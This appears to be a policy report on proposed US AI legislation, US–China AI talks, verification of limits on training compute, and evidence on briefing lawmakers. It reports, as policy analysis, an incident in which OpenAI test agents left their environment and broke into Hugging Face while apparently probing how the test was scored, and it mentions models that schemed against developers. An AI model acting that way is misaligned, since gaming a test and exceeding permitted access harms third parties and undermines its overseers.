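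Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until the government has a system to regulate it. A summary of their plan defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), which most people would call AGI.

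Crowell & Moring says the bill's criteria for banning an AI system include speeding up AI research and gaining unauthorised access to secured computer systems. Existing models have already gained such access, so the ban might cover products that companies sell today if meeting one criterion is enough.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Sanders answers that when a car is heading for a cliff, you brake. A ban doesn't depend on judging each model correctly, but it does need a workable definition of what is banned. It also needs other countries' cooperation to prevent superintelligence rather than just move its development abroad.

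The main proposals compare as follows. A dash marks a point that their published summaries leave open.

| Proposal | Covered developers | Regulator | Who tests | Power to block | State law | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | More than $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending over three years | New under secretary in Commerce | Licensed private verifiers, for the very largest | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules within 180 days, main duties after a year |
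| FRONTIER, revised | – | Commerce | Private verifiers | Yes | Federal floor | – |
| SAFE draft | Frontier developers | Commerce, through CAISI | Embedded government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Federal floor | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR | Developers of advanced models | Commerce | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Stricter laws survive | – |
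| Kill Switch | Over $100m training cost and $500m yearly revenue from the system | Homeland Security | – | Slowdown or shutdown order | – | Rules within 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus $500m yearly AI revenue or $1bn research spending | Commerce | Self-certified evaluators | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides state frontier laws | – |
| Jayapal's charters | All "AI companies" | Congress and a new authority | Government facilities | No release without approval | Stricter laws survive | – |
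| Sanders–Casar | Developers of superintelligence and other advanced AI | New federal agency | – | Permanent ban, plus a pause | – | – |

### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR concluded in its review that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

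The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act, a response to this kind of event, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. But the bill would probably not have applied to it. The bill only counts incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the attack left the test when it reached another company's live systems. But the bill also only covers systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million the year before, and OpenAI hadn't released the model its agents used.

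The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers routinely provoke models to misbehave, and the government doesn't need a report each time a model does so in a sealed environment. But the bill could exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test, and still cover models that a company uses internally.

FRONTIER would have done better, because OpenAI is large enough to fall under its strictest duties and the bill covers models in internal use. Unlike California's law, it counts loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody is harmed, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says companies would have 72 hours to report one. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI identified its agents, the report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. An emergency order could then have stopped further tests, but only if officials believed that the agents threatened harm on the scale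 of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

SAFE would have had the best chance of preventing the attack. An embedded evaluator might have found the weakness in the test environment beforehand, or asked about the irregularities that OpenAI noticed weeks earlier. But the evaluator could just as easily have missed the problem, as OpenAI's own staff did. Hugging Face could probably have claimed compensation under the bill's liability rule.

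MONITOR requires a licence before release, so OpenAI wouldn't yet have needed one for this model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would probably have heard about the incident, but stopping further tests would have required proving in court a risk of mass casualties or vast damage. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would have prevented the test, along with most other work on advanced AI.

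### What an 18-month delay would mean

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months later. Researchers often measure AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

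METR's tracker put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026. The bill's duties would start 18 months after it passes. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time, from 16 hours to about 360, or nine 40-hour weeks. If it doubled only every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, it would grow about sixfold, to a little over two 40-hour weeks. If Congress takes six months to pass the bill, the duties would start two years from now, and at the faster pace the horizon would have grown 64-fold.

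These figures are rough. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the starting point is uncertain, and the trend could slow. Still, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If it does, SAFE's limits on it would start too late even if Congress passed the bill in January.

An agency needs time to hire people and write rules, and duties that begin before anyone can check them achieve little. FRONTIER allows only 180 days for its main regulations and a year for the first frameworks and audits. Congress could also start with the simplest parts of SAFE, such as incident reporting and access for evaluators, and leave the technical standards for later.

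### Getting a bill through Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed must start again. Obernolte hopes House Republicans can pass the summer version of his bill before then, while Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

The committee process slows the bills further. The Great American AI Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where neither Obernolte nor Trahan had a leadership role, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security committee.

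A single committee on AI might help, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, hasn't ruled one out. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and rejected the industry's own calls for regulation, so any strong bill needs either his agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

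Some Republicans want rules for AI. Maloy backs SAFE, and Moran backs the Kill Switch Act and helps lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. Purser told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because states are passing laws so quickly.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, expects disclosure and outside audits to advance first because both the big developers and safety advocates support them. That favours a bill like FRONTIER. Embedded government evaluators and limits on the speed of development would be harder to pass because companies would have much more to lose.

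## International bodies and the talks between the United States and China

None of the bills before Congress would bind a Chinese developer, and if the danger is a system that nobody can control, it hardly matters which country builds it. Opponents of national limits say this gap makes the limits pointless or even harmful, because a company that holds back lets a rival abroad build the same system first, perhaps with less care.

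This is a strong argument against expecting one country's ban on superintelligence to keep anyone safe, but it is weaker against most other rules. The Hugging Face breach began in an American company's own test, and a rule requiring companies to seal test environments would have made it less likely, regardless of what Chinese companies did. National rules also make an agreement easier to reach, because a government can't credibly promise that its companies will stay under a limit if it can't find out what they are training or stop them.

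Some influential Chinese experts would accept rules but not a slowdown. After Amodei and Altman published calls for caution on 30 November, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both men advise the government but don't speak for it. Their remarks suggest that an agreement on incident reporting would be easier to reach than one on limits.

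### Shared assessment

Governments are unlikely to limit a technology together if they disagree about what it can do. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to give them a common account of what AI can do. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, have nominated members of its advisory panel, and AISI provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

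The writers review published research and whatever companies disclose. They have no right to see a model or a company's records, so they can't settle a dispute about an unreleased system. The report has also lost some political support. Bengio told TIME that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition.

The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside their remit. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is valuable because it gives countries without AI companies a say in the assessment, but it has no testing staff of its own and no power to investigate.

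### Joint testing

AISI, CAISI and their counterparts elsewhere belong to a network that began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as members. Britain coordinates the network, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. The first used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. The third, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. These exercises help institutes find where their results differ because of how they tested. Any treaty that limited what models can do would need agreed testing methods.

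The network has no laboratory or inspectors of its own and depends on what its members can spare. It can't compel developers, or even its own members, to share models. AISI found this in September, when the US government asked American companies to withhold theirs. China isn't a member, though it set up a counterpart organisation in 2025.

### Summits and the Security Council

Political leaders have met at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 won wide support but is not binding. Each host sets a new agenda, and no permanent staff check whether countries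 or companies kept their promises from the last summit.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to be more regular and to include every member state. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The scientific panel presents its report at the Dialogue, which can't adopt binding rules.

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, according to AP. Getting two rival chief executives to deliver that warning was an achievement for those who want international rules. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so the Council is unlikely to do anything the two governments haven't already agreed on.

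### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The present round began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who thought such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so each side has a reason to be guarded.

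US and Chinese officials held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump and Xi had met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence".

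China describes the same two arrangements but calls the second the "China-US AI dialogue", as in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The accounts differ more in wording than in substance, and neither is very detailed. The White House gave no start date for the channel. It also didn't define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

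Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session was confirmed for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session by 4 December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

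Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if both governments honour the agreement, it does not limit how companies develop AGI.

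### What a hotline needs

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger the channel. He told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents and assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

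The United States doesn't yet meet Triolo's first condition. California and New York require reports, but only to state officials. If American AI agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, no general federal law would have required their developer to tell the officials who would have to call Beijing. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its agents were probably responsible. During a week like that, the Chinese government might well have assumed that the attack was deliberate, and even with a working hotline, American officials could not have honestly told it otherwise.

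Trade officials run the dialogue, which helps keep it on the leaders' agenda but means the two countries' other disputes can disrupt it. In November the US imposed new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, though the leaders expect to meet again in Miami before then. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

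### How to verify a limit on training runs

A limit on large training runs would require far more than a hotline, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's, so it would rule out models much weaker than today's best.

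How hard a limit is to verify depends mostly on how many chips it takes to break it. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that came out in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, one chip would do about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips. With servers and cooling, each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would draw about 45 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, an amount a large office building might use.

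Verification starts with locating the chips. This is easiest for new chips, because very few factories can make them and inspectors could record each one as it leaves. For chips already sold, governments would have to piece together sales and customs records. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a further check, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for checking location, so this check is feasible now for chips whose owners cooperate.

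Smuggled chips are a harder problem. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that 7% of China's advanced computing power would come from smuggling by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If Chinese developers had the equivalent of a million H100s, the smuggled share would equal 70,000 H100s, enough for two hidden runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The institute expected nearly a third of the computing power to come from rented data centres abroad. Both forecasts were made before November's restrictions took full effect, but they suggest that a treaty would also have to bind the countries that host those data centres.

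Next, governments would declare their data centres. The draft treaty would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, so smaller clusters could safely go unmonitored. Governments could declare their largest sites almost immediately, but finding every cluster of a few dozen chips in universities and private companies would take much longer.

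Inspectors would then visit the sites. They could already count chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration and measure how much electricity the building uses. They would find it much harder to establish what the chips are computing, because the same chip can train a new model or answer customers' questions on an old one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would hand over a record of the model's training, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check whether the results matched the snapshots.

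Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. A sample of 100 would have a 96% chance of including at least one chip from that run. If the run used only 320 chips, inspectors would have to check more than 9,000 to have a 95% chance. These figures hold only if nobody can tamper with the snapshots, and chips today don't have a logging system that rival governments would trust.

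The last step is to look for undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses methods including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers. A 45-megawatt site needs large cooling equipment and a heavy power connection, so intelligence agencies have a good chance of spotting it, unless it is hidden inside a factory or the developer splits the run among many small sites. A half-megawatt site would hardly stand out anywhere. To find one, governments would have to rely on chip records and insiders willing to talk. The draft treaty also provides for inspections at suspected sites.

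*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) concludes that governments could eventually check compliance using six largely independent methods, based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. With existing methods, governments could probably police a limit of about 10²⁶ operations if they allowed inspectors in, though not with complete confidence. A limit of 10²⁴ would require control over nearly every advanced chip. In an emergency, inspectors could check that a data centre is switched off, which is much easier than telling what it is computing.

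### Would an IAEA for AI work?

People who want a body to carry out these inspections often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. It has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Its inspectors make roughly 3,000 visits and other field checks each year. They count nuclear material and install seals and cameras, aiming to detect whether a state has diverted enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

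Under a stronger agreement called the Additional Protocol, which most countries have accepted, inspectors can also visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can't force their way in, but if a state refuses, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against it.

The agency's record is mixed. In the 1980s, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. In 1992, the agency's measurements showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong, but North Korea expelled the inspectors ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors have often found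 evidence of cheating, but they can't make other governments respond well to it.

Another problem with the IAEA as a model is that it checks only the civilian sites that the United States and China volunteer, because they are among the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would have to open those two countries to inspection first. American and Russian arms-control agreements may be a better guide, because they let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. The last of them, New START, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

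Advanced chips are harder to make than enriched uranium, and their production depends on a handful of companies in a few friendly countries, which helps inspectors. But a limit on computation is harder to maintain than a limit on uranium, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, while a bomb always needs roughly the same amount of uranium. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²³ in two years, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Such research is much harder to inspect than a building, and restricting it would put scientists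 under surveillance for their ideas.

A stolen model is also easier to hide than stolen uranium. Its weights fit on a few hard drives and give off no radiation, and a thief can copy them while leaving the originals in place. A verification system could stop a country from training a dangerous model, but it would do little about a model that already exists.

The IAEA also took decades to become capable. It opened in 1957, but its inspectors learned little in Iraq because they visited only declared sites. In response, governments agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access. An AI inspectorate would need comparable powers from the start.

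## How researchers reach lawmakers, and what experiments show works

A national or international AI inspectorate would need lawmakers to approve its powers and budget, but few lawmakers employ anyone who has studied AI. About 16% of the 96 congressional offices in a 2019 experiment had someone with a doctorate in any subject, according to *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* by Crowley, Scott and colleagues.

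British parliamentarians have even less help. Leticia García Martínez briefs them for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reported that an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mostly handle constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as drafting a speech.

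García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an American advocate with similar stories. One member of Congress didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model and see how it works. The director of a district office asked for something that explained what a data centre is.

Lawmakers vote on medicines without being pharmacologists, so knowing little about AI needn't disqualify them from voting on it. But they need advice from people who have no commercial interest in it.

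### The office Congress closed

Congress used to have its own technical experts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in 1974 and wrote about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Shortly before it closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and $22 million a year, more than twice CAISI's budget even before adjusting for inflation. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, approved its studies. The reports usually set out several options and their likely consequences, leaving the choice to Congress.

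In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to help cut Congress's own spending. Some members also thought the office was slow or suspected it of favouring Democrats. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

Congress still gets some technical advice. The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that writes assessments like those of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and the Congressional Research Service answers members' questions. But Congress no longer has an office that does only this work, with senior members of both parties on its board to defend it. A revived OTA would have to work faster, because the old one's big studies often took more than a year, and by then developers would have replaced the AI models being studied.

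California has a quicker arrangement for health insurance. When legislators propose to make insurers cover a treatment, a programme based at the University of California analyses the bill in about 60 days. The legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* all considered independent research bodies like this one the most effective and feasible way to get more evidence into lawmaking. One also said it "would be great if academics contacted us more".

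### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to members she had no connection with and offering them a 45-minute briefing. She kept following up with people who hadn't replied, and says nobody got angry and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested too. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings to members of the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, or to their staff.

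Her advice to other campaigners suggests that a briefing went roughly like this:

1. She began with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and handed over the list of people who had signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were on it. She found that members took the claim more seriously from them than they would have from a campaigner.
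2. She explained that engineers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line. The model learns from data, so even its developers understand little of how it works.
3. She described experiments in which models had schemed against their developers, and brought newspaper articles, which members often asked to keep.
4. She pointed out that a company must show that a bridge, a drug or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it.
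5. She asked the member to support a public statement.

Members and staff raised objections that a technical paper probably wouldn't have anticipated. One member thought a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous. A staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Some suspected chief executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, and García Martínez replied that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, give the same warnings. Another parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through to ask what a single member could do. After that, she tried to mention practical next steps earlier.

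Staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would put their name to a statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians ControlAI had met had done so. By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 supporters, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, roughly one in 15 members of the two Houses.

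Nearly all these figures come from ControlAI or people close to it. The post's authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a possible conflict of interest. They say that about 48.5% of members who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so dozens of members probably signed without a briefing. This fits García Martínez's account that recruitment became much easier after the first 40 or 50 names because supporters began introducing their colleagues.

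The signatures are also limited evidence of support for a ban. The signatories warned that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but they only asked the government to deliver the binding regulation it had already promised. ControlAI began arguing for a prohibition later, as members learned about the subject.

### What followed, and who deserves the credit

Peers discussed superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. The next month, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath publicly called for Britain to lead the way to a moratorium (*Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, and 11 co-sponsors proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government has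 since rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict the "precursors" that could lead to such a system. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this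 one was unlikely to get much further without the government's support.

ControlAI can fairly claim to have contributed wording to a bill, and it probably hastened the debates. It is much harder to say how many members would have come to agree without it. García Martínez herself mentions two other causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Sobel's bill also came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody has compared the members ControlAI briefed with similar members it did not brief.

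The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for its size, with about three staff working on Parliament. But the authors picked well-known and relatively successful campaigns, and a signature meant something different in each. The most useful comparison is probably with The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, which collected 412 MPs' signatures and got a binding climate law within three and a half years. It also had a far bigger staff than ControlAI and a subject that most politicians already accepted.

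ControlAI has mostly reached people who don't run the government. According to the post, ministers had 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. When Burnham warned MPs in November that AI was at a "tipping point", he cited AISI. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A government may listen more readily to experts it employs, such as those at AISI, though years of pressure from Parliament could have made it more willing to hear them.

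### What the experiments measured

Campaigners can't know what would have happened without their campaign. Researchers can get closer to an answer by choosing at random which lawmakers receive the information. But the outcomes that are easiest to measure, such as clicks on a link, are many steps removed from passing a law.

The one large experiment on AI policy, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), measured clicks on links in emails. In late 2021, the two researchers, both at Purdue University, emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each office received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts with a fact sheet. The control group got only background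 on the think tank that sent the emails. The researchers also varied whether a message stressed ethics or competition with other countries.

The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories increased it by 34%. These two approaches did about equally well, and ethical messages did about as well as economic ones.

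These are relative increases, so they can sound bigger than they are. If 50 out of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, 64 would have responded to the facts and 67 to the story. A click may also come from a junior staffer, and it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when legislators presumably received much less email about AI.

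Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) calls this a dilemma, because the legislatures that are hardest to reach may need the information most. But legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to respond.

Crowley and colleagues tested a programme that matched researchers with congressional offices, a more demanding approach than sending an email. In 2019 they randomly assigned 96 offices and 226 researchers to either the programme or a control group. Staff asked each office in the programme what it needed to know about child and family policy, assembled and trained a small team of suitable researchers, and arranged meetings. Nobody in the programme lobbied. The control offices received links to public research.

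Offices in the programme were about 23% more likely than those in the control group to introduce a bill on children or families that mentioned research. They also rated research 7% more useful for understanding issues. They did not rate it more useful for designing or defending a particular policy, and they introduced no more bills on children or families overall.

This is better evidence than clicks because it concerns the text of bills. But a bill counted as using research even if it only called for a new study, and the experiment didn't measure whether any bill became a better law. The offices had agreed to take part, so they may have been more open to researchers than most. The team also designed the programme it was testing. Still, the help clearly kept researchers involved with policymakers, while those in the control group became less involved over time.

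The strongest evidence of a change in policy comes from a Brazilian experiment unrelated to AI. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier studies had shown to increase payments. About 38% came, heard a short talk without jargon or complicated tables, asked questions and took away a printed summary.

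Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the control group, 32% were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points, though the data would fit a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to 21 points. If the estimate is right, inviting 881 mayors to a session that was repeated a few times led about 34 municipalities to adopt the policy, which is a very good result for so little work.

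Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without the research would have worked as well, since the mayors may just have needed reminding that the letters existed. More importantly, the letters were cheap, uncontroversial and within a mayor's own power, while a frontier AI law needs hundreds of votes and has well-funded opponents. The result therefore supports briefing an official who can act alone, such as an agency head writing a rule, more than briefing one of 435 representatives.

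Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings changed legislators' positions on actual bills. He briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on four bills each, picked at random from a list of 16. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. However, he worked for a caucus inside the legislature, which gave him standing that most outside researchers lack.

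### Whether to ask for something

ControlAI always ended its briefings with a request, while Crowley's programme avoided making any. There are arguments for both approaches. García Martínez treats a public signature as the best test of whether a briefing worked, because parliamentarians are too polite to say that it wasted their time. Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* says lawmakers generally consider university researchers more reliable than lobbyists and think tanks, and that researchers' information is most credible when they aren't promoting a political agenda. Its author helped create the matching programme.

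A researcher probably can't be both an advocate and a neutral expert to the same lawmaker for long, because asking for a ban, for example, makes it harder to serve as a neutral expert afterward. Some institutions avoid this conflict by staying out of advocacy. Princeton University, for example, opened a State AI Policy Forum in September 2025 as a neutral place for state legislators and their staff to learn about AI (Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*).

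### Testimony and written evidence

Researchers can also put their views on the public record. In Britain, a parliamentary committee that opens an inquiry publishes its questions and accepts written evidence from anyone. Its staff read the submissions, and members invite some of the writers to answer questions in person. The government normally replies to the committee's report within about two months. Submitting written evidence is the easiest channel for a researcher without connections, and it only requires writing a few pages.

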